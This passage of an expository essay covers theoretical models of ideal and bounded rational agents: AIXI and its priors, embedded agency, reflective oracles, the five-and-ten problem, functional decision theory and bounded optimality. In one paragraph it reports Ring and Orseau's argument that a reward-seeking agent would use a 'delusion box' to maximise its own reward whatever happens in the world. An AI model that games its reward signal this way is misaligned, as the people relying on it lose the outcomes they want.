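Leike and Hutter also undermine the main claims that AIXI is optimal. They prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This is because, for any policy and any rival, some computable environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore doesn't set it apart from other policies. The Legg–Hutter score also depends on the choice of machine. On one machine,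 an agent that does nothing gets very nearly the top score, and an AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum when measured with another.

In AIXI's defence, the machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring that the chosen machine be easy to translate into some reference machine leaves open which reference machine to use.

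Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if it were true. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a limit-computable agent, based on the earlier agent BayesExp, whose average performance eventually approaches the best available, whichever machine is used.

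BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also satisfy the guarantee by falling into an inescapable trap, because nothing it does there makes any difference and its performance is therefore the best still available. In the button example, forced exploration is an improvement if the fear of red is unfounded and a disaster if it is justified. The agent can't work out whether the fear is justified by reasoning alone, and it can't test it safely.

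### An upper limit without a recipe

Although AIXI can't be built and may not even behave well, Genewein and colleagues still use it in their June 2026 report to think about systems more capable than today's. Researchers can forecast such systems by extrapolating from current ones, but the future systems may turn out to be very different. Genewein and colleagues therefore also treat AIXI as the theoretical endpoint that increasingly powerful systems could approach without reaching. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine.

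The comparison with thermodynamics is slightly too generous to AIXI. Engineers can calculate a heat engine's maximum efficiency from two temperatures, but nobody can calculate AIXI's score or how far below it a given system falls. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward.

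Genewein and colleagues also suggest that training large language models may approximate part of AIXI. During pretraining, a model predicts the next piece of text and receives a penalty based on the probability it gave the correct answer, such as 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 or 3 bits for 1/8. The total penalty is the number of bits the text would take up if compressed using the model's predictions, so a model that predicts better also compresses better. Solomonoff's mixture is the theoretical limit of both, since it favours short programs that reproduce the data. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large enough model on varied enough data could in principle approach that limit.

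This covers only the predictive half of AIXI. Developers would still have to add planning to get an agent, for example by letting the model search through possible actions before it chooses. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far current agent software and reinforcement learning provide this planning. They describe their arguments as "neither complete nor conclusive", and grant that Universal AI, their name for the theory, has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. Trained models are still weak at continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

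Less ambitious approximations of AIXI exist. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) cites 2011 work by Joel Veness and colleagues, whose agent uses a much smaller family of models instead of the set of all programs, and plans by random sampling instead of exhaustive search. This agent can run on a real computer, but its hypotheses are no longer guaranteed to include the true environment.

To remedy an unsuitable choice of machine, the report suggests training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This could help with dogmatic priors, because a recording of someone safely pressing the red button would give an agent stuck on green evidence it would never collect itself. But the agent would also have to believe that the button will work the same way for it, and a dogmatic prior could rule that out.

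### Goals other than reward

AIXI, as Hutter defined it, maximises only reward, which theorists regard as a weakness. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, discusses an agent that can use a "delusion box", a device that alters the agent's observations. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued that a reward-seeking agent would use the box to give itself the maximum reward regardless of what happened outside it. Hibbard's solution is for the agent to learn a model of the world and calculate utility from the model's state.

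In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions. The agent assigns a utility to each complete history of its actions and observations, and needs no reward signal. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the utility.

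Without that condition there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and receives a reward of 1 − 1/t if it does so in cycle t. Waiting one more cycle always increases the reward slightly, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Since there is no best cycle to press in, even an agent with unlimited reasoning can't find one.

The extension also has to handle programs that stop producing observations. AIXI can't exclude them, because no algorithm can identify them all, so it gives some credence to histories that break off. Many theorists treat this credence as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is equally natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next, and they examine a cautious rule under which the agent assumes the worst possible continuation.

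Whether the end of an interaction is interpreted as death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action pays 1 per cycle, while a risky action pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance each time of ending the interaction before it pays. Rewards in the first cycle count for half, those in the second for a quarter, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3 if the ending means death, with no further reward. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes it will get the lowest possible reward from then on. When that reward is 1 per cycle, the risky policy is worth 4/3, so this supposedly cautious rule favours the risky action. Wyeth and Hutter don't think ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst, and they leave the right treatment open.

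### What remains when computation is limited

AIXI is still an upper limit on the expected reward of computable agents under the same prior, because it maximises expected reward over all policies, including the computable ones.

Leike and Hutter also prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Rewards in the distant future count for very little, so an agent could use an enormous table listing AIXI's action for every possible history over, for example, the first million steps, and act arbitrarily after that. The proof shows that such a table exists, but filling it in would require knowing what AIXI would do.

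The negative results also apply to limited agents. Without evidence, no amount of computing lets an agent choose correctly between heaven and hell, and Leike and Hutter note that dogmatic priors can trap Bayesian learning agents in general. Limited agents can also use AIXI's reasoning about exploration. An agent with a short list of hypotheses can calculate whether to press the red button, as AIXI would, though the quality of the list limits the quality of its conclusion.

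Agents with limited computing power do not learn as fast as AIXI. The bound on the prediction errors of Solomonoff induction is stated in terms of observations and leaves out the computation needed to find programs that fit them, so a limited agent may have all the data it needs and still not find the pattern. Unlimited computing would not remove every difficulty, because AIXI is uncomputable and so isn't among the programs it uses to represent the world.

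## What goes wrong when an ideal agent reasons about itself?

AIXI can leave itself out of its hypotheses because its equation places it outside the world it acts on. A real machine runs on hardware in that world, where other agents may be trying to predict it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters, Alexei and Emmy.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He works out what each series of presses would produce and picks the best. He never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game.

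Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same materials as everything else, so the world can damage or copy her, and she can alter herself. Her choice is also a fact about the world, and since she will take only one action, it isn't obvious what it means for that action to be better than the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded.

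### Why AIXI can't represent another AIXI

AIXI is an agent like Alexei. Its hypotheses take its actions as given, so it never has to model where those actions come from. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out that AIXI assumes no event in the environment can overwrite its policy. If someone were about to rewire the computer it ran on, AIXI would still expect to choose its later actions by the same equation.

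We can't add AIXI to its own list of hypotheses, because the list contains only programs and AIXI is uncomputable. When two AIXIs meet, neither has a hypothesis that correctly describes the other, so the theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth no longer applies. Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI would still predict nearly as well as any program on its list. But the known guarantees about its actions assume that the true environment is on the list.

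Wyeth and Hutter test the most direct way of embedding AIXI, which is to use Solomonoff's mixture to predict the agent's actions as well as its observations. They call the result joint AIXI. They consider an environment that returns each action as the reward, so that 1 earns 1 and 0 earns 0, a pattern a person would spot within a few rounds. They prove that, for some sequences of actions, the mixture never settles into confidently predicting that the reward will match the action. These sequences are uncomputable and constructed to cause this failure, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. Rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities add up to 1 removes the problem in deterministic environments.

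### Agents that predict each other

Even with unlimited computing power, two agents can't always predict each other. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player, Same, wins a dollar if the choices match, and the other, Different, wins if they don't. Suppose both are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If Same is going to play heads, Different predicts this and plays tails. But Same can predict that too, and so plays tails. Whatever they choose, one of them loses, and it would have chosen differently if it had predicted correctly, so they can't both predict correctly. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, they call each other for ever.

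Game theorists avoid this by letting players randomise. If both play heads with probability 1/2, neither can do better by changing its own strategy, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But this solution treats players as special objects, listed separately from the rest of the world.

It also leaves open how players could learn about each other. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players of a repeated game converge to something close to a Nash equilibrium if each initially gives the others' actual strategies a positive probability, called a "grain of truth". It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

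*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small set of strategies that contains a best response to any belief about which of them the opponent is using. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who believes the opponent is using one of these strategies should cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then defect first, which is also a strategy in the set. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set.

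The general solution uses an oracle, which in computer science is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle can tell whether any ordinary program will stop, but it can't in general predict programs that consult it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that can handle such programs. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

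The last rule prevents paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may give either answer.

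The same thing happens in Matching Pennies. If Different played heads with probability 0.6, Same would do best to play heads every time, and Different would then do best to play tails every time. Both players are indifferent only when each plays heads with probability 1/2, and the oracle can then randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who use a reflective oracle to choose between actions always play a Nash equilibrium, even though they treat each other as ordinary parts of the environment.

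Leike and colleagues then used these oracles to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy along with the best responses to beliefs about the class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, corrected and completed this work, and proved that Bayesian players who use the class converge to near-equilibrium in known repeated games. If the players also have to learn what game they are in, an unfounded belief that exploring is harmful can still keep them from doing it, as it did with AIXI. The convergence proof for that case requires the players to use Thompson sampling.

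An AIXI that considers environments with access to a reflective oracle can represent a world containing agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, which AIXI is not, so programs can at least approximate them.

But the agents need unlimited processing power, so, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the model still assumes logical omniscience. The shared reflective oracle's answers also select an equilibrium for the agents, whereas real people need a convention or some experience to settle on one. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, for example, both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria.

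### Beliefs about whole universes

A Google team working with Hutter extended this approach in November 2025. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each of the agent's hypotheses is a whole universe, represented by a program that generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent learns about itself as it learns about everything else, and its actions become evidence about which universe it is in.

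This affects how it treats agents that resemble it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent and its psychological twin choose in separate rooms. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so an agent will defect if it considers only what its act will cause.

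Suppose instead that the agent thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the other player will make the same choice as it does, whichever that is. Given that it cooperates, it expects 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Given that it defects, it expects 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. It therefore cooperates, as it would for any chance of a match above 0.5005. The team proves that a Solomonoff-style prior over universes always links an agent's policy to its environment in this way to some extent, because a universe whose inhabitants share code has a shorter description.

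The team offers two ways to make such an agent's beliefs consistent. One uses reflective oracles, which can treat programs that never produce an output as if they had produced one. The other uses a "reflective universal inductor", which excludes those programs and predicts universes whose inhabitants consult the same inductor. But it requires every agent to have the same prior and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Both versions are uncomputable and require all the agents to share one oracle, which the team calls "precomputed consistency".

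### Taking $5 instead of $10

Consistent predictions about what an agent will do don't determine what would happen if it did something else. Fallenstein and colleagues simply give their agent a program that returns the outcome of each possible action. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show what can happen if an agent has to work out these outcomes from its own code.

The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and that of its very simple universe, which pays out whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though the $10 is plainly worth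 more.

One reason is how logicians use "if". In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, whatever Y may be. For example, "if Paris is in Spain, then 2 + 2 = 5" is true because Paris is not in Spain. Logicians call such statements vacuously true.

The other reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as arithmetic, in which a proof is a finite text that a program can check line by line. Because checking a proof is a computation, the system can prove statements about what it can prove. Löb showed that it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for those statements P that it can also prove.

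The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Using a technique of Kurt Gödel's, write a sentence S that amounts to "if S is provable, then P".
2. Suppose S has a proof. The system can then prove "if S is provable, then P". By checking the proof of S, it can also prove "S is provable". Together these give a proof of P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
3. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
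4. That is exactly what S states, so we have just proved S.
5. S is therefore provable, and it follows from S that P is true. We have now proved P.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The agent can reason about P as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will find the proof during its search.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the $5.
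3. The universe will then pay $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent will not take the $10, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.

These steps follow from the source code, so the agent can prove the conclusion. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P. It finds that proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, but it contains no error. Everything the agent believes is true, including that if it takes the $10, it gets $0. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10. This is a more serious problem for the theory than the objection that it assumes correct reasoning, because the agent reasons correctly and still takes the smaller bill. To choose well, it needs to know what would happen if it took the $10, and it can't learn that from a statement that is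 true only because it doesn't take the $10.

The agent could instead search for proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first ones it finds about both bills. It would then take the $10, because in this universe the truth about each bill is very easy to prove. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. In a more complicated universe with the same payoffs, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

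Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't avoid the difficulty. The usual way to evaluate taking the $10 is to ask how likely each payment is given that the agent takes the $10, which means dividing by the probability that it does. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code knows what it will do, so if it will take the $5, it gives taking the $10 a probability of zero and has to divide by zero.

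### Uncertainty, practice and distance

One repair is to keep every action's probability above zero, since a machine's hardware is never certain to work. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* includes a condition of this kind, the "grain of uncertainty", which gives every action a positive probability after every possible history.

The division then has an answer, but it can be a bad one. Suppose an agent expects to take the $5 and gives itself a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the $10. It thinks that if it takes the $10, there is a 90% chance that a cosmic ray will have damaged its circuits and it will drop the money. Its expected payoff from taking the $10 is therefore only 0.1 × $10 = $1, so it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example of an agent that always takes the left path because it would go right only if a cosmic ray had driven it insane.

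The Google team proves a general version of this result, a counterpart to AIXI's dogmatic priors. For any fixed deterministic policy, an agent can have beliefs that make that policy look best, because any departure from it would be strong evidence of being in a low-reward universe. The grain of uncertainty doesn't rule out these beliefs.

An agent with such beliefs might discover its mistake if we forced it to experiment. Under epsilon-exploration, an agent occasionally takes a random action, so if it faces the two bills many times, it will sometimes take the $10 and see that it gets $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent do something different whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

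An action taken unpredictably can have different results from the same action taken as a habit. In one example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only in rare random experiments, the interviewer may overlook them, so stealing looks profitable in the experiments. If the agent acted on this result, it would start stealing on purpose, and the interviewer wouldn't hire it.

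The agent could also think about itself as if it were someone else. People seem to do something like this. When people are asked what would happen if they took the $5, they might say that they would have to be blind to do it, but they would still know that they would end up with less money. A program could do the same by replacing its own decision with each option in turn in its model of the world and working out what follows. The agents in *Reflective Oracles* choose this way.

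This solves the five-and-ten problem, provided the agent knows which part of the world to replace. Demski and Garrabrant argue that whoever writes down a decision problem has already solved most of it by dividing the world into an agent and everything else. An embedded agent has to find that division itself. It may also need to replace more than one part of the world. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent that replaces only its own decision treats its twin's choice as fixed, and defects. The twin reasons the same way and also defects, so each receives $1,000.

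### Choosing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares would replace the decision wherever it occurs. In functional decision theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The twins compute the same function, so if it outputs "cooperate", both cooperate.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other almost certainly will too, although neither affects the other. They call this subjunctive dependence, meaning that both results depend on the same computation.

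The two main rival theories are causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would cause, and evidential decision theory, which ranks them by how good the news of each would be. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a form of the evidential theory. Two standard puzzles distinguish all three theories.

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. A causal theorist takes both, because the money is already in place. An evidential theorist takes only the opaque box. A functional theorist does too, because the predictor's model of the agent computes the agent's decision.

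In the other puzzle, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under the standard evidential theory, the agent should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The functional theory, like the causal one, allows it to smoke, since the lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision.

Causal theorists reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that anyone can invent a puzzle that rewards a bad rule. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards agents for what they will choose, however they arrive at it, and that any agent can win by predictably taking one box. They add that a causal agent that heard about the game in advance would bind itself to take one box, but would see no reason to bind itself not to smoke.

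### If the computation had come out differently

To follow the functional theory, an agent has to compare the outputs its function might give, but a deterministic function has only one output for a given input. If the function returns "one box", then the statement that it returns "two boxes" is a mathematical falsehood, like 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,337. In standard logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the agent could conclude that taking two boxes would earn it a billion dollars, or that doing so would earn it nothing. The theory therefore needs an account of logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true if a computation had a different result.

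It isn't clear what such an account would hold fixed. If 6,288 + 1,048 were 7,337, would 6,288 + 1,049 be 7,338, or would it still be 7,337? If an agent's function returned "two boxes", an exact copy would presumably do the same, but a copy with one line changed might not, and a program that usually reaches the same answers by another method might not either. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent's control over other programs falls off sharply as they become less like it, but leave open how this would work.

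Philosophers have debated such conditionals without AI in mind. On the standard account, which derives from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, every conditional that starts from an impossibility is true. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate the problem using the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's attempt to square the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true and "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false, but the standard account makes both true.

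Huang and Wen's logic allows some of these conditionals to be false. It includes worlds where gold has the wrong atomic number but ordinary logic holds, and worlds where ordinary logic fails. A selection function picks the worlds relevant to each supposition. Huang and Wen prove that the system is sound and complete, but its rules only limit which worlds the selection function may pick, so someone still has to choose them. For Newcomb's problem, that means deciding what else would change if the agent's function returned something different. An agent could use this logic to state its counterfactuals, but it would need another source for them.

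*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes logical counterfactuals as "not yet mathematically well-defined". Without a definition, functional decision theory doesn't always identify a rational action, so it is incomplete as a general theory. Two people could apply it to the same agent and get different answers if they disagreed about what would follow from a different output. By contrast, Demski and Garrabrant can write out the whole procedure of the proof-seeking agent in the five-and-ten problem in a few lines, but the agent wrongly takes the $5 bill instead of the $10 bill.

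Functional decision theory is well defined once someone has specified which parts of the world depend on the agent's function, as Yudkowsky and Soares do for twins and accurate predictors. Causal decision theory also needs someone to specify what each act would cause, and few people would call it meaningless for that reason. This defence is fair, but the causal theorist has an advantage, because we can test what a drug causes by giving it to some patients and not to others, whereas no experiment can show what would happen if a sum had a different answer.

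Demski and Garrabrant offer a broader defence, which is that the puzzle shows nobody has explained what choosing involves, even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger amount. They don't expect future machines to be unable to choose the larger bill. People do choose the $10, so they must be doing something right, and a theory of what they do could be useful even if nobody ever ran it as a program.

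The Google team prefers to avoid logical counterfactuals. Its agent is unsure which program it is running, so it can use ordinary conditional probability to work out what to expect given that it takes a certain action. This makes the theory precise, but whether the agent takes the $10 depends on its prior.

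## Can rationality be defined for agents that reason imperfectly?

People take the $10 bill without being logically omniscient or having a finished theory of counterfactuals, and it would be strange to call that choice irrational. Several researchers have tried to define rationality in a way that a limited agent can satisfy, but it is hard to do this without also classing bad reasoning as rational.

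### Good enough, and worth the effort

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has stable preferences, knows almost everything relevant and can calculate which available action is best. Simon proposed satisficing instead. A satisficer takes the first option they find that reaches an aspiration level, a threshold for an acceptable outcome (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, someone selling a house might accept the first offer of at least $15,000.

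Suppose the offers are spread evenly between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for each one costs the seller $500. With a threshold of $15,000, the seller will see two offers on average and sell for about $17,500, which leaves $16,500 after the cost of waiting. With a threshold of $19,000, the seller will see ten offers on average and sell for about $19,500, which leaves $14,500. The best threshold, about $16,840, leaves the seller only about $340 more than the first, so a rough guess can do nearly as well as an exact calculation.

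But a seller who satisfices still has to know how offers are distributed to work out that $15,000 is a sensible threshold and $19,000 a poor one. Satisficing shortens the search, but the agent still has to judge correctly whether each option is good enough. A seller can see this at once from an offer, whereas a chess player may need a lot of thought to judge a move.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality ignores those costs. Counting them can change which methods look rational. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested in 1969 that even a method that produces intransitive preferences might be superior once we allow for the effort it saves.

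Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), doubt that Good's definition can be made precise in a useful way. For example, a chess player with three minutes to move could examine many lines of play, some of which would lead her to the best move she could find in that time. If type II rationality requires her to examine one of those, then choosing what to think about is about as hard as choosing the move. Russell and Subramanian observe that she would usually play the same move as an agent with no limits. Good's definition would then describe an ideal agent again.

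### The value of a calculation

Stuart Russell, co-author of the AI textbook, and Eric Wefald avoided this problem in work from 1988 to 1991. Their agent judges a computation by its expected benefit, since the result can't be known in advance. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out their definition. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops computing and acts.

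Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth 14 with probability 0.3 and 6 otherwise. B's expected value is 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.4, so without further thought the agent takes A and gets 10. If it first finds out what B is worth, it can take the better option, for an average of 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.2. Finding out therefore raises the average by 1.2. An agent that would lose 1 in the process should still find out, but one that would lose 2 should just take A.

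Looking only one calculation ahead would be simpler, but it can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the agent must evaluate B in two stages, each of which subtracts 0.4 from the value it gets. B is worth 14 only if it passes both. B has a 0.6 chance of passing the first stage and, if it does, a 0.5 chance of passing the second. Passing the first stage raises B's expected value only to 10, the same as A's, so the first stage alone can't improve the decision. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore takes A. An agent that plans for both stages loses 0.64 on average, because it needs the second stage only 60 per cent of the time. Its expected value is 11.2 − 0.64 = 10.56.

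In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove that the one-step rule never recommends another calculation when the optimal policy would stop, though it often stops too early. They also prove that the average number of calculations an optimal policy makes is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each calculation. In the example with A and B, a cost of 0.1 per calculation would limit the average to 12.

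On rare occasions, even an optimal agent will spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes, for a small fee each time. If one simulation succeeds and the next fails, the agent is exactly as uncertain as before, so if a simulation was worth the fee at the start, it is worth it again. This can happen any number of times in a row, and the fees add up.

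The theory has been useful in game-playing programs, many of which choose moves by simulating random games. The standard method for choosing which move to simulate next came from the theory of slot machines, where every trial costs money and a player benefits from avoiding machines that seem poor. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so this method neglects unpromising moves too much. It also has no rule for when to stop. Hay and colleagues' rules, which estimate the value of each simulation, performed better in the board game Go. Psychologists apply the same trade-off to people. *Resource-rational analysis* argues that limits on computation can reconcile people's impressive cognitive abilities with their apparent irrationality.

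The agent no longer needs to know what B is worth, but it needs a good estimate of how likely the calculation is to change its choice. If the chance that B is worth 14 is actually 0.03, finding out is worth only 0.03 × 4 = 0.12, so an agent that gives up 1 to do so loses more than it gains on average. Such estimates are easier to get right for a game program, which makes millions of similar decisions, than for an agent facing an unfamiliar problem. Russell and Subramanian note that even with perfect estimates, planning the calculations is often harder than solving the original problem.

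### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian conclude that we should optimise the agent's program instead of its actions or its deliberations. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better:

l_opt = argmax(l) V(l, M, E), where l ranges over every program that machine M can run.

V is the expected utility of running the program on that machine, averaged over the environments E that the agent might face. Thinking time needs no separate penalty, because the environment carries on while the program runs. A chess program that searches to the end of the game would choose the right move but might take 10^50 times too long, and would lose on time.

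A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess. That program is bounded-optimal, even though it will sometimes miss a win. It doesn't have to be logically omniscient or decide how to decide, so the definition removes both problems for the agent. Russell and Subramanian say they can't yet identify the program.

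Russell and Subramanian do find the best programs for some much simpler machines. A mail sorter, for example, might have to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives, using methods that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are right 20, 50 and 70 per cent of the time. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, the most accurate method finishes in time for only 30 per cent of letters, so it sorts 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 per cent correctly. The 5-second method sorts 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent correctly. It is often better still to run a quick method first and then a slower one, so the machine has an answer ready if a letter arrives early. In their simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network when letters arrived six times a minute, with no extra computing power.

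These results allow for some mistakes by the designer. Suppose the designer learns the methods from examples, so that each is at most 0.02 less accurate than the best possible method of the same speed, and estimates each one's accuracy to within 0.01. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program falls short of the best by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04.

The designer may not even need to know the deadline. The program can run the best method for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on, keeping the best answer so far. If the deadline is 5 seconds, a program designed for it can do no better than the 8-second method. The doubling program finishes that method after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, so on a machine four times as fast it will finish before the deadline. Russell and Subramanian call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine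 faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. They hope this weaker standard will be easier to apply to complex agents.

Limits can also change which behaviour is rational. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated for a known number of rounds, unlimited players reason backwards from the last round and defect throughout. The game theorist Abraham Neyman showed that players with limited memory can mostly cooperate in equilibrium.

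Bounded optimality defines rationality for a real machine without referring to what an ideal agent would do. But it leaves the reasoning to the designer, who must specify the likely environments and search an enormous set of programs, using the designer's own probabilities instead of the agent's credences. If the designer wrongly thinks that letters usually arrive a minute apart, the sorter that looks best will be too slow. Oesterheld and colleagues add that boundedly optimal agents are hard to design in general, and that the designer may face the same paradoxes of self-reference as an ideal agent.

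### Paying for information

Other researchers have tried to predict how a limited agent's mistakes will be distributed. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from the probability p₀(x) that the agent would choose option x without thinking, which might reflect its habits. Thinking changes this to a new probability p(x), and a bigger change costs more. The agent's best compromise maximises

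Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x))

The first sum is the expected utility of the choice. The second is the information cost, and β measures how cheap information is for the agent. The logarithm follows from assumptions about cost, mainly that narrowing the options in two steps costs the same in total as doing it in one, and that reaching a less probable result costs more. The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z

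where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent has two options, with utilities 1 and 0, and starts with no leaning towards either. At β = 1 it chooses the better one with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 per cent of the time. At β = 5 it does so 99 per cent of the time. If it has a strong habit of choosing the worse option, with p₀ = 0.1 for the better one, these figures fall to 23 and 94 per cent. At β = 0 the agent follows its habits, and as β grows without limit it becomes a perfect maximiser.

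In this model, the best policy makes some mistakes. At β = 1, always choosing the better option carries a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, which leaves a net gain of 0.31. Tossing a coin carries no penalty and gains 0.5 on average. Choosing the better option 73 per cent of the time gives a net gain of 0.62. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) shows these compromises as a curve, where each point is the best trade-off between utility and uncertainty.

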